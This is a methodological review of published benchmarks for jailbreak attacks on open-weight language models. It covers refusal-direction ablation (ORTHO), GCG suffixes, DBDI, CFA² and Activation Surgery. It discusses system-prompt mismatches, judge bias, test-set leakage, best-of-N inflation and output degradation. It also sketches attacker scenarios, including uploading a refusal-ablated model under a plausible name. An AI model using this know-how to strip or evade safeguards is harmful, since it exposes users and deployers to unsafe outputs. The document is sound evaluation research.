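On Llama 2 7B, ORTHO scores 12 points below GCG when both are run with the system prompt. Without the system prompt, ORTHO scores 45 points above GCG, but this comparison is unfair because the GCG figure was still measured with the system prompt. GCG might also do better without it, but the table doesn't include that result.

The system prompt has little effect on the Qwen models, and Qwen 14B complies less often without it. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the wording of the prompts alone doesn't explain why Llama 2 differs, although Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal. They suggest that the two families may respond differently to system-level instructions in general.

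Calibration may also affect the result. "Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" gives a chat template for Llama 2 with no system prompt, so the paper seems to have estimated and selected the refusal direction without one and then tested the edit with one. GCG avoids this mismatch if it searches for its suffix with the system prompt already in place. The published 22.6% may therefore understate how well ORTHO can do against Llama 2's system prompt, and finding out would require recalibrating it with that prompt present.

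An attacker who has the weights can delete the system prompt and has no reason to keep it, so the relevant success rate for this attacker on Llama 2 7B is 79.9%.

Keeping the system prompt is right when the attacker doesn't control it. Customers of a hosted chatbot don't control it, but they can't use ORTHO either, because they can't edit the weights. An attacker could use ORTHO without controlling the prompt by uploading an edited model under a plausible name and waiting for a company to run it with the company's own system prompt. A developer might also keep the prompt to measure how much protection it adds.

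The two GCG columns differ because of a smaller mismatch in the requests counted. ORTHO's figures cover the 159 standard requests in HarmBench's test set, while the GCG figures beside them cover all 200 standard requests, including 41 that the benchmark reserves for tuning. The GCG figure of 34.5%, for example, is exactly 69 of 200 requests but can't be a whole number out of 159. Arditi and colleagues were right not to test ORTHO on the other 41, since they had used 32 of HarmBench's tuning requests to select their direction. They could have taken the GCG figures from HarmBench's results for the test set alone. The correction is small, but on Qwen 7B it turns ORTHO's 0.3-point deficit into an exact tie, at 126 successes each.

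With the system prompt in place, ORTHO has a higher attack success rate than universal GCG, its closer counterpart, on Llama 2 7B (22.6% versus 20.0%) and on both Qwen models that have a figure. Its rate is slightly lower than universal GCG's on the two larger Llama 2 models.

### How large a gap chance can produce

ORTHO's 22.6% on Llama 2 7B is 36 successes in 159 requests. A different set of 159 similar requests would have given a somewhat different number. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate $\hat{p}$ on $n$ requests is

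$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 36 out of 159 it runs from about 17% to 30%. For GCG's 51 successes on the same requests it runs from about 25% to 40%. The intervals overlap, so it's not obvious that GCG is really the stronger attack here, even with a gap of 9.4 points.

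Overlapping intervals are a crude test, however, because both attacks faced the same requests. What matters is how often exactly one of them succeeded. If $b$ is the number of requests on which only GCG worked and $c$ the number on which only ORTHO worked, the difference in success rates and its standard error are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}.$$

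The totals fix $b - c$ at 15 but don't determine $b + c$. If GCG broke every request that ORTHO broke and 15 more, then $b = 15$ and $c = 0$, and the 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 14 points. If the two attacks never broke the same request, then $b = 51$ and $c = 36$, and the interval is about −2 to 21 points. The same two percentages can therefore be decent or fairly weak evidence for GCG, depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap, which a table of averages doesn't show. Publishing the outcome for each request would provide this information without new experiments.

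Without paired results, small benchmarks can detect only large differences between attacks. Near a success rate of 50%, testing each attack on 100 requests gives a margin of error of about ±14 points on the difference between two attacks. Reducing it to ±10 points takes about 190 requests per attack.

Repeating an experiment on the same requests doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of requests. Zhang and Sun left out standard deviations and significance tests because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time, but their results still depend on which requests they used. Zhou and colleagues report standard deviations over three runs with different seeds, and give ORTHO's score on Llama 2 7B as 22.60 ± 0.64. Even with 400 requests, the margin for sampling error at that rate would be about ±4 points, so ±0.64 greatly understates the uncertainty in the comparison.

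### What DBDI's authors copied

The HarmBench table in the DBDI paper reports new results for DBDI and takes all other figures from Arditi and colleagues. The second row for each model uses a simplified chat template. Zhang and Sun put the ORTHO results without a system prompt in those rows, and so treat the two conditions as equivalent.

| Row in the table | DBDI | ORTHO | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
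| Llama 2 7B, default template | 91.8% | 22.6% | 69.2 points |
| Llama 2 7B, simplified template | 93.0% | 79.9% | 13.1 points |
| Qwen 7B, default template | 83.4% | 79.2% | 4.2 points |
| Qwen 7B, simplified template | 79.5% | 74.8% | 4.7 points |

Zhang and Sun cite DBDI's 69-point lead in the text of their paper. The lead may reflect a real advantage, since DBDI's success hardly changes between templates, but it could also come from calibrating DBDI under the template used in the test. If an attacker can choose the template, the fair comparison is between each attack's better result. On Llama 2 7B, DBDI's better result is 93.0% and the other attack's is 79.9%, a lead of 13.1 points.

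The Llama 2 7B row also contains a copying error. Zhang and Sun list 17.0% for GCG and 34.5% for AutoPrompt, an older attack that also uses gradients to choose tokens. Arditi and colleagues report the reverse, which matches HarmBench's published results. The Qwen row has the two attacks the right way round. The swap doesn't affect DBDI's top ranking, but it halves the apparent success rate of GCG, the standard prompt attack. Zhang and Sun may have copied the error from another paper, since their text credits ORTHO's 22.6% to the TwinBreak paper rather than to the paper that introduced ORTHO.

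The Qwen rows have a worse problem because they may compare attacks on different models. The only Qwen model Zhang and Sun list as tested is Qwen 2.5 7B, from 2024, but the figures for the other attacks are for the original Qwen 7B, from 2023. If the list is right, the leads of 4.2 and 4.7 points don't show which attack is better.

The copied and new figures may not be on the same scale. With no attack, the copied success rate for Llama 2 7B is 0.0%, but elsewhere in the paper Zhang and Sun measured 7% for the same model and benchmark with the default template. That difference must come from the requests, the judge or some other part of the set-up. DBDI's results also vary between tables. With the simplified template, it scores 95% in one table and 93.0% in another on Llama 2 7B, and 85% and 79.5% on Qwen. These discrepancies are too small to cancel the 13-point lead on Llama 2, but they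 are as large as the leads on Qwen.

### When the judges differ

The 7% most likely comes from the choice of judge. Zhang and Sun name Llama Guard 3 as their judge for HarmBench, but the copied figures come from HarmBench's own classifier. HarmBench's classifier is given the requested behaviour and checks whether the answer carries it out, while Llama Guard checks whether a conversation contains unsafe content. An unpleasant answer unrelated to the request could therefore count as a success under Llama Guard and a failure under HarmBench's classifier.

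HarmBench tested this case with the first version of Llama Guard. It paired requests with harmful answers to other requests, and Llama Guard judged 73% of the pairs correctly, compared with 93% for HarmBench's own classifier. Llama Guard 3, a later model, may well do better.

Some algebra shows how much a judge can move a score. Suppose that an attack truly succeeds at a rate $p$, and that the judge recognises a share $s$ of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share $f$ of the failures. The reported rate is then

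$$\text{ASR} = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If an attack truly succeeds 20% of the time ($p = 0.2$) and the judge accepts 90% of those successes ($s = 0.9$), the measured success rate is 19.6% when the judge wrongly accepts 2% of failures and 26% when it wrongly accepts 10%. These wrong acceptances raise the measured rate most when the attack usually fails, because there are more failures to misjudge.

Using one judge for every attack removes most of this problem but perhaps not all of it, since $f$ can depend on the attack. An edited model may fail by drifting off the subject and a role-play prompt by producing fiction, and the same judge may be stricter about one failure than the other. Checking for this requires reading a sample of answers from each attack.

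Comparison is also difficult because some attacks use a judge while they search. PAIR does so after every attempt, and SM stops when a judge accepts the answer. If the same judge produces the final score, the attack has already searched for answers that judge accepts. HarmBench provides a separate classifier for the search and forbids attackers from optimising against the one that produces the results. An internal intervention chosen by success rate also needs one judge for the choice and another for the final score.

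### Where the CFA² baselines come from

Zhou and colleagues tested four models with their default system prompts and say they used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The table shows their figures for CFA² and four of its eleven baselines. SM and DSN search for a suffix, so CFA² and ORTHO are the only methods in the table that change the model.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | Llama 2 7B (2023) | Mistral 7B v0.2 (2023) | Gemma 2 9B (2024) | Average |
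|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA² | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| SM | 80.6% | 92.1% | 99.5% | 95.2% | 91.8% |
| DSN | 61.3% | 58.3% | 92.3% | 89.1% | 75.3% |
| GCG | 15.7% | 32.5% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 47.7% |
| ORTHO | 17.1% | 22.6% | 60.3% | 52.7% | 38.2% |

HarmBench's published results cover two of these models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and five of the baselines: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN, TAP (a branching version of PAIR) and PAP (which rewrites requests to be more persuasive). All ten overlapping figures match to the last published digit. Three fresh runs would almost never reproduce ten percentages exactly, so Zhou and colleagues very probably took them from HarmBench. Reusing published figures is fine if a paper marks them as copied, but the table doesn't, and it attaches a standard deviation to each one. It's unclear what those deviations measure.

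Zhou and colleagues describe ORTHO as a baseline they re-evaluated, but its 22.6% on Llama 2 7B also equals the original figure, which covers only the 159 standard requests. An attacker who has the model's weights can leave out the system prompt. If that gave the 79.9% that Arditi and colleagues report, ORTHO's average would rise from 38.2% to 52.5% and pass GCG's. This calculation mixes conditions, so it isn't a fair ranking either, but it shows how much one result can change the average.

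A larger problem with the copied figures is the choice of requests. The figures are HarmBench's results for all 400 text behaviours, including 100 copyright requests, for which a hash check accepts an answer only if the model reproduces the passage. A model that doesn't remember the passage can't do this, even if an attack stops it from refusing. In the published results, no attack got Mistral 7B to reproduce more than 9% of the passages.

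To score 99.7% on Mistral under the hash check, the model edited by CFA² would have had to recite nearly every copyrighted passage, which isn't plausible. Zhou and colleagues must either have left out the copyright requests or have judged them with the classifier, the only judge they name. Either way, the GCG figure they list next to CFA² comes from a harder test. If we leave out the copyright requests, GCG's score on Mistral rises from 69.8% to 90.3%, and CFA²'s lead falls from 30 points to about 9. The 90.3% combines 88% on the 200 standard requests with 95% on the 100 that include a passage of context. On Llama 2 7B, GCG rises from 32.5% to 42.3%, and CFA² is still far ahead.

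HarmBench's results predate Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, so the figures for those models must come from another source. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same five prompt attacks score 15.67%, 19.67%, 7.67%, 6.67% and 4.33%. Each score is a multiple of a third of a percent, as it would be for 300 requests, the number of text behaviours excluding the copyright ones. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that GCG's average of 47.7% may combine results from different sets of requests.

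### Calibration requests in the test set

The 100 calibration requests in CFA²'s HarmBench test can't account for its score, as a worst-case calculation shows. Suppose that a test has $N$ requests, that $m$ of them also served for calibration, and that the reported success rate is $p$. In the worst case the attack succeeded on all $m$, and its rate on the others is

$$p_{\text{held-out}} \ge \frac{Np - m}{N - m}.$$

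The CFA² paper gives HarmBench's full size as 510 behaviours. For that size and $p = 0.991$, the rate for Llama 2 7B, the bound is $(505.4 - 100)/410$, or 98.9%. It is 98.8% for the 400 text behaviours and about 98.7% for the 300 left after removing the copyright requests.

The same overlap could matter a lot for a weaker attack. The version with matched prompts but no sparse autoencoder averaged 48.5%. If it also succeeded on all 100 calibration requests, its rate on the others could be as low as 36% if there were 510 requests in total, or 31% if there were 400, both below ORTHO's 38.2%. This is unlikely, but the reported averages don't rule it out, so the 10-point gain from matched prompts is much less secure than the overall result.

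Overlap between the calibration and test requests also lets test data influence choices other than the direction. After picking a candidate feature, Zhou and colleagues checked that removing it made the model comply with the calibration requests, which are part of the test. They also compared success rates for different numbers of candidate features before recommending a number. If those comparisons also used the benchmark, the final score partly reflects settings tuned to it.

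A second benchmark could resolve this, but the CFA² paper's AdvBench test has the same overlap, because the method was recalibrated on 100 AdvBench requests and then tested on all 520, including those 100. CFA² scored 98.5% on Llama 2 7B and 99.2% on Mistral 7B. For comparison, the paper uses results that Fu and colleagues had published for GCG, AutoDAN and SM. This time it marks every copied figure and warns that the Mistral versions might not match, which is the right way to use a copied baseline. The copied figure for AutoDAN on Mistral is 99.5%, slightly above the CFA² score.

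A direction found on HarmBench and tested unchanged on AdvBench would be more convincing. Zhang and Sun tested DBDI this way, extracting vectors from one benchmark and testing them on the others. Even then, it's worth removing duplicates, as Arditi and colleagues did, because some benchmarks include requests taken from others.

### Counting the attempts

Every attack in these tables involved trying many options and keeping what worked. ORTHO tests perhaps a hundred candidate directions, and GCG tests hundreds of thousands of suffixes per request. Zhang and Sun searched a grid of values for DBDI's two strength parameters to find the highest success rate. These numbers aren't directly comparable, but readers need to know them, and whether the selection happened before or during the test.

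Choosing an attack's settings by their results on the test requests inflates its success rate, even if all the settings are equally good. Ordinary tuning avoids this by choosing them before the test, on separate requests. Suppose that 100 settings each have a true success rate of 50% and that someone tries them all on 100 requests. If the results were independent, the best setting would score about 62% by chance alone. Real settings tend to succeed on the same requests, so the inflation would be smaller, but not zero.

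It can be hard to tell from a paper whether its headline result is the best of several attempts on the test set, as DBDI shows. Zhang and Sun tried five sparsity levels for their vectors on Llama 2 7B. The success rates ranged from 90.96% to 97.88%, which is also the AdvBench score they quote in the abstract. They say they tuned the two strengths on a dedicated validation set. If they chose the sparsity there too, it would be unsurprising for that level to do best in the test as well. If they chose it from these five results, 97.88% is the best of five attempts.

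Some attacks, such as Activation Surgery with its 32 settings, choose the best setting separately for each test request. This is legitimate because a real attacker can also read the answers and keep the best, but a rival attack should then get as many attempts. Extra attempts help more on some requests than on others. If each harmless twin had an independent 39.8% chance of success on every cyberattack request, three twins would have reached 78%. Jenny and colleagues reached 69.1%, presumably because some requests are harder and all three twins fail on them.

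Researchers who have already run many attempts can work out what a smaller budget would have achieved. If $c$ of $n$ attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that $k$ of them picked at random would include a success is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 4 of 32 attempts at a request succeed, a single attempt drawn at random from them has a 12.5% chance of success, and a random draw of eight has a 70% chance of including at least one success. Averaging these chances over requests gives each attack a curve of success rate against number of attempts, and two attacks can then be compared at any given number of attempts.

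Random sampling creates extra attempts in the same way. If a paper samples five answers per request for one attack and counts the best, an attack with a 20% chance per answer can reach 67%. All three comparisons used deterministic decoding, which gives one answer per request. The length limit should also be the same for every attack, because an answer may be cut off before it reaches the harmful part.

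A baseline can also be weak because it was tuned too little or on the wrong model. Jenny and colleagues found that the thresholds that worked on Mistral 7B were far below the lowest one in the grid they had used for Llama 4. Someone who reused that grid on Mistral would probably have concluded that Activation Surgery doesn't work there.

### Conditions to match

The table lists what a comparison should hold constant and a way for a reader to spot trouble.

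| Condition | What the researcher should do | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Run every attack with it, without it, or both ways; recalibrate internal attacks for each | Whether every column has figures for the same condition |
| Test requests | Use one list for all attacks and publish the outcome for each request | Whether each percentage corresponds to a whole number of requests |
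| Judge | Use one judge and version for final scores, and another during any search | Whether the success rate with no attack agrees across sources |
| Decoding | Fix the sampling rule, the length limit and the number of answers per request | Whether "success" means one answer or the best of several |
| Tuning trials | Tune each attack on the target model, and report the number of settings, suffixes or twins tried | Whether the new method got more attempts than the baselines |
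| Held-out data | Keep test requests out of estimation and out of every choice of layer, strength or feature | Whether the calibration and test sets come from the same benchmark |

The whole-number check works only when each request gets one verdict. HarmBench reports averages for attacks that produce several prompts per request, and these need not correspond to a whole number of successes.

### Whether to compare success rates at all

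Jenny and colleagues decline to compare Activation Surgery with other jailbreaks for two main reasons. First, their attacker can change activations and leaves the text alone, whereas most published attacks assume black-box access and rewrite the text. Second, and more important in their view, papers define success differently. Many count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a vague one, while Jenny and colleagues require an answer that someone could act on. They add that extra effort on each request raises the success rate without necessarily making the answers more useful. They conclude that comparing percentages alone can mislead.

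This is a convincing argument against copying a number from another paper's table, and the errors above support it, but it is a weaker argument against running a comparison. Directional ablation needs the same access as Activation Surgery and also leaves the prompt alone, so the attacker's position is the same in both. The researchers control the definition of success, so they could put the answers from directional ablation through their own ranking and manual review. They could also match the effort by giving ablation 32 settings to choose from for each request.

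Matching the conditions doesn't answer every objection. A person has to write each twin, and the skill this takes has no equivalent in computer time. In a comparison with PAIR, the attackers would still have different access, so the results could usefully show how much more an attacker gains by having the weights, but not that one method is better designed. A ranking also adds little if the aim is to learn which layers produce refusal, as it partly was for Jenny and colleagues.

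All the models in the three comparison tables date from 2023 and 2024. Activation Surgery mainly targets Llama 4 Scout, from 2025, but deliberately doesn't rank attacks. Head-to-head results on newer models, whether published or newly run, would be a better basis for choosing a baseline for a current model, because the attacks' ranking doesn't carry over reliably even between models of the same age. With default system prompts, GCG clearly beats ORTHO on Llama 2 70B but ties with it on Qwen 7B, though both models came out in 2023.

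## Checking that the altered model still works

An attack can stop a model from refusing without getting anything useful out of it. When Arditi and colleagues asked an edited Gemma 7B how to make a bomb, it gave roughly the recipe for a bath bomb, using baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt. A keyword rule would count this as a success. Other non-refusals may be incoherent or answer a different question.

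Prompt attacks and internal interventions can both degrade a model's answers, but for different reasons. A prompt attack doesn't change the model. It adds unusual text to the input, such as gibberish after the request or a role-play script around it, and the damage ends when the attacker removes that text. An internal intervention changes the model's computation while leaving the prompt clean. Later layers may then receive hidden states unlike any that occurred in training, and the output can become repetitive. A weight edit also affects every other request, so it needs testing on ordinary tasks as well as harmful ones.

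### Perplexity and collapse

The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1})\right).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 to the two tokens in a text, its perplexity on that text is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

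Researchers can measure the altered model's perplexity on ordinary text to see whether it still predicts language well. They can also use a language model to measure the perplexity of the altered model's answers, to see whether these read like normal text.

Arditi and colleagues took the former approach and reported the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. They measured it on web pages, answers from the Alpaca dataset, and answers that each unmodified model had written. On the models' own answers, directional ablation raised the loss most for Yi 34B, from 0.191 to 0.259, which raises the perplexity from 1.21 to 1.30. On the other two sets, it never raised the loss by more than 0.04.

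These numbers mean little without the unmodified model's score on the same text. The unmodified Gemma 7B had a perplexity of about 393 on web pages, probably because it predicts text outside its chat format poorly.

Zhou and colleagues measured the perplexity of the attacked model's output. They compared CFA² with a random intervention and with the same analysis and intervention applied to ordinary activations ("raw neurons") instead of sparse features.

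| Intervention | Success rate | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Random, on sparse features | 5.2% | 8.55 |
| Chosen, on raw neurons | 48.5% | 652.40 |
| Chosen, on sparse features (CFA²) | 98.5% | 9.35 |

The paper concludes that ordinary activations mix several concepts, so intervening on them damages more than just refusal. That may be right, but the table is weak evidence for it. The paper doesn't say which model was attacked, which model scored the text, or what the unattacked model would have scored. The random intervention is a poor substitute for the unattacked model's score, because a model that complies only 5.2% of the time is presumably writing mostly refusals, and stock refusals are easy to predict.

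The average perplexity of 652 is also difficult to reconcile with the results for directional ablation, which works on ordinary activations too and barely changed the loss. If most of the raw-neuron answers were gibberish, it's hard to see how 48.5% of them satisfied the judge. A few extreme outputs could explain the high average. For example, if 99 answers have a perplexity of 10 and one has a perplexity of 64,200, the average is about 652. The median, or the share of answers above some threshold, would have been more informative.

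The rows may come from different tests. The 48.5% equals the four-model HarmBench average that Zhou and colleagues report for matched prompts without sparse features, but CFA² averages 99.45% in that experiment. The 98.5% matches CFA²'s AdvBench score on Llama 2 7B.

Even a well-documented perplexity score misses many problems. A refusal, an answer to the wrong question and a confident falsehood can all be fluent. Repetition can even improve the score. After a model has written "Here" several times, the next "Here" is easy to predict, and if each one has a probability of 0.95, the perplexity is only about 1.05.

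Dang and Ngo look for repetition with a file-compression program. They call an output degenerate if it is at least 200 bytes long and compresses to less than a fifth of its size, which ordinary prose of that length rarely does. This test would miss a string of random characters, which barely compresses but has high perplexity, so it's sensible to measure perplexity too.

Their main success rate is "fluent-only": a degenerate output counts as a failure whatever the judge decides. They report the share of degenerate outputs separately as a collapse rate. Relying on the judge would have been risky, because Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier agreed on fluent text but not on collapsed text. In a sample of 120 collapsed outputs from Gemma 2 9B under plain last-layer ablation, Llama Guard 3 labelled 98.3% harmful and HarmBench's classifier labelled 1.7%.

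Without the filter, Llama Guard 3 gave plain ablation a success rate of 64.8% on Gemma, compared with 18.4% for the corrected version, which rarely collapses. With the filter, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%, putting the corrected version slightly ahead. Almost all of plain ablation's 46-point lead came from Llama Guard 3 classifying repeated words as harmful content.

### Benchmarks for general ability

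An altered model may still write fluently but be worse at reasoning or recalling facts. Arditi and colleagues tested all 13 of their models on six standard benchmarks before and after the ORTHO edit. The table shows the accuracy of five models on three of these: MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

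| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.8 → 65.0 | 75.9 → 74.3 | 51.7 → 48.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 56.8 → 54.8 | 48.1 → 41.8 | 51.6 → 47.9 |

The average drop, excluding TruthfulQA, was below 1%, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 points on MMLU and 1.3 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning.

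TruthfulQA scores fell for every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The benchmark's questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so part of what it measures is close to refusal. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version called this "the eternal question" and suggested reasons for official secrecy. Removing the refusal direction also seems to make a model less likely to contradict the user, which a researcher could count as damage or as part of the intended effect.

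ORTHO did well on these benchmarks, but they were a fairly easy test. The selection step had already rejected any direction whose removal substantially changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts, and nearly all the benchmark questions are harmless. So the benchmarks don't measure how well the edited model handles the requests it used to refuse. Arditi and colleagues also ran them without chat templates, as a public leaderboard does, and they say that each of their coherence measures is flawed in some way.

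Multiple-choice tests can also miss changes in a model's free-form answers, because the model only has to rank four letters. In Dang and Ngo's experiments, no intervention moved MMLU by more than 0.7 points, yet plain ablation substantially changed 88% of Gemma 2 2B's free-form answers to harmless prompts. When another model compared the old and new answers, it rated neither clearly better in 23 of 24 combinations of model and method. In the remaining case, Gemma 2 9B with an offset like the one Marshall and colleagues proposed, it rated 28% of the changed answers worse and 4.5% better.

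Interpreting a benchmark score also requires a rule for how much loss is acceptable, and *TamperBench* limits how much ability a model may lose in an attack.

### Sorting refusals from unrelated and actionable answers

Checking relevance matters most for Activation Surgery, because copying too much from the harmless twin prompt makes the model answer that prompt instead of the harmful one. Jenny and colleagues therefore sort outputs into refusals, unrelated or vague answers, and actionable answers, and count only the actionable ones as successes.

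GPT-4.1 sorted the answers from all 32 settings. It reliably recognised refusals and unrelated answers, but it often accepted vague answers as actionable. In one test with many more settings, some of the answers that reached the next stage gave only general information and advised the user to sign up for a training course.

They added a ranking to deal with this. GPT-4.1 did badly when asked to put a whole list of answers in order, but it could compare two at a time, so they used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Every answer starts with 1,000 points. If answers A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score for A and its new rating are

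$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad R_A' = R_A + 40\,(S_A - E_A),$$

where $S_A$ is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. The winner of a first comparison moves to 1,020 and the loser to 980. Beating an answer rated 400 points lower earns only 3.6 points. They ran 25 comparisons for every answer that passed the filter, so ten answers meant 250 comparisons.

Even the top-ranked answers may be useless, so the researchers also read the top three themselves. The attack succeeded on 171 of 520 requests to Llama 4 Scout, or 32.8%, though their introduction gives the rate as 30%. The rate was 39.8% for cyberattacks, 27.9% for misinformation and discrimination, and 24.1% for weapons and killing. Without the attack, the model gave actionable answers to 8.0% of requests in each of the first two categories and to none in the third.

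### What the best of 32 settings measures

The 32.8% isn't comparable with the success rate of an attack that uses one setting throughout. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if setting $j$ gives an actionable answer to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ requests, the two rates are

$$\text{best of 32} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, a_{ij}, \qquad \text{setting } j \text{ alone} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{ij}.$$

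The published total of 171 successful requests is compatible with an average success rate per setting anywhere from 1% to 33%. The average would be 1%, or about five requests, if each of the 171 worked with only one of the 32 settings, and 33% if every setting worked on all of them.

Taking the best answer across settings also hides damage to the model. A setting can produce nonsense on most requests without lowering the score, as long as another setting works. The result shows what an attacker willing to try every setting can obtain, but not whether a model altered in one fixed way still works. ORTHO makes a single edit, so its success rate includes every answer that the edit spoils.

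The 7.1% for the unattacked model has a similar problem, because it comes from one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 plain requests with no attack, sampled 50 answers to each with the randomness set very high, and found at least one success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same model and requests, using one answer each. Many of the requests weren't really harmful, so the 83% overstates the danger, but it shows the effect of repetition. A better control for Activation Surgery would sample 32 answers to each request from the unmodified model and put them through the same filter, ranking and inspection.

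Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mismatch in a published ranking. Generation Exploitation, a decoding attack, had scored 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, but Generation Exploitation was scored on the best of 392 answers per request and GCG on a single answer.

### Scoring how useful an answer is

StrongREJECT's ratings for how specific and convincing an answer is are meant to catch answers that are fluent and relevant but too vague to help anyone. Under the instructions that Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, the judge must give the higher rating when in doubt, so the scoring is slightly generous by design.

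Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A rule that detects refusals by keyword overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT's two judges and HarmBench's classifier were all within about 0.02 of the human average. The keyword rule's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so attacks it ranked higher tended to rank lower with humans. The correlation was 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier and at least 0.85 for both StrongREJECT judges.

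A convincing answer can still be false. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) addresses this with questions that have known answers. It compares the attacked model's accuracy with that of the same model before researchers trained it to refuse:

$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

If a model originally answered 80% of the questions correctly and answers 60% correctly under attack, the tax is 25%. The accuracy under attack covers only the questions the model doesn't refuse, so a weak attack isn't penalised twice for refusals. Measuring the tax would be a useful addition to ORTHO's benchmarks because it tests the model on questions it had been refusing.

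### Putting prompt attacks through the same checks

Suppose an internal attack produces 100 answers and 80 of them aren't refusals. If 30 of those 80 are incoherent and 10 are off-topic, only 40 count as successes, and the success rate falls from 80% to 40%. The incoherent answers have to stay in the total, because leaving them out would give 40 out of 70, or 57%, and the attack would score higher for breaking the model.

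Now suppose a prompt attack gets 60 non-refusals, of which 6 are incoherent and 4 are off-topic. Excluding these lowers its success rate from 60% to 50%. The internal attack leads by 20 points on non-refusals alone, but trails by 10 after the checks. Checking only the internal attack would be unfair to it, since that would compare its 40% with an unchecked 60%.

Prompt attacks can fail these checks. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that gibberish suffixes may provoke rambling answers that judges mistake for successes. They also cite the Generation Exploitation study, in which a judge accepted outputs containing only an end-of-text marker until the researchers filtered them out.

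A prompt attack leaves the model unchanged, so running MMLU on the model alone would show no loss of general ability. Souly and colleagues instead rewrote 171 MMLU questions with each of 37 jailbreaks and gave them to GPT-4o, which had no reason to refuse them. They also sent harmful requests, rewritten in the same ways, to Dolphin, a model without safety training. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most. Researchers can test a universal GCG suffix the same way. A prompt-specific suffix is harder to test because the attacker fitted it to one request, but researchers can still send that request and its suffix to a model like Dolphin and see whether the answer gets worse.

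The loss in capability varies by model, so researchers need to measure it on the model they are attacking. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. More capable models lost less, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. However, losses tended to persist on tasks that required heavy reasoning.

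## Counting the cost of each kind of attack

A fair comparison has to count the work done before the first request as well as the work done for each one. Prompt-specific GCG spends minutes searching for a suffix for every request, while a model with edited weights needs only the time it takes to generate an answer, but the setup for some internal attacks includes running GCG.

### One-off costs, costs per prompt and access

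The one-off cost $F$ of an attack covers collecting prompts, finding a direction and tuning the settings. The cost per prompt $c$ covers any search for that particular request, plus generating the answer. For $N$ prompts, the total is

$$T = F + Nc.$$

Almost all the effort in ORTHO and CFA² goes into $F$, as it does in universal GCG, which reuses one suffix. Most of the effort in prompt-specific GCG, PAIR and SM goes into $c$.

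Access to the weights is a separate requirement, and it's hard to express in hours. Anyone can download an open model, though running one with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone at the usual precision. An outsider would have to steal a closed model's weights, and one who can't do that can't attack its activations, however much time the attack would save per prompt. PAIR doesn't need the target's weights, but its second model and its queries may cost money. Zhang and Sun assume an attacker who already has the weights but little computing power, which suits a downloaded model and leaves only $F$ and $c$ to compare.

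### The times reported for CFA²

Zhou and colleagues list the time each attack takes per prompt.

| Attack | Work for each prompt | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Genetic search for a prompt | about 425 s |
| SM | Suffix search guided by hidden states | about 403 s |
| DSN | Suffix search | about 342 s |
| GCG | Suffix search | about 340 s |
| PAIR | Repeated queries | about 45 s |
| CFA² | Ordinary generation | 2.4 s |

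On these figures, CFA² is about 142 times as fast as GCG. Zhou and colleagues warn that the times exclude CFA²'s offline stage and aren't hardware-matched. They don't name the model they timed. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes for a GCG test case on a 7-billion-parameter model, so the 340 seconds for GCG here may reflect faster hardware, a shorter search or both.

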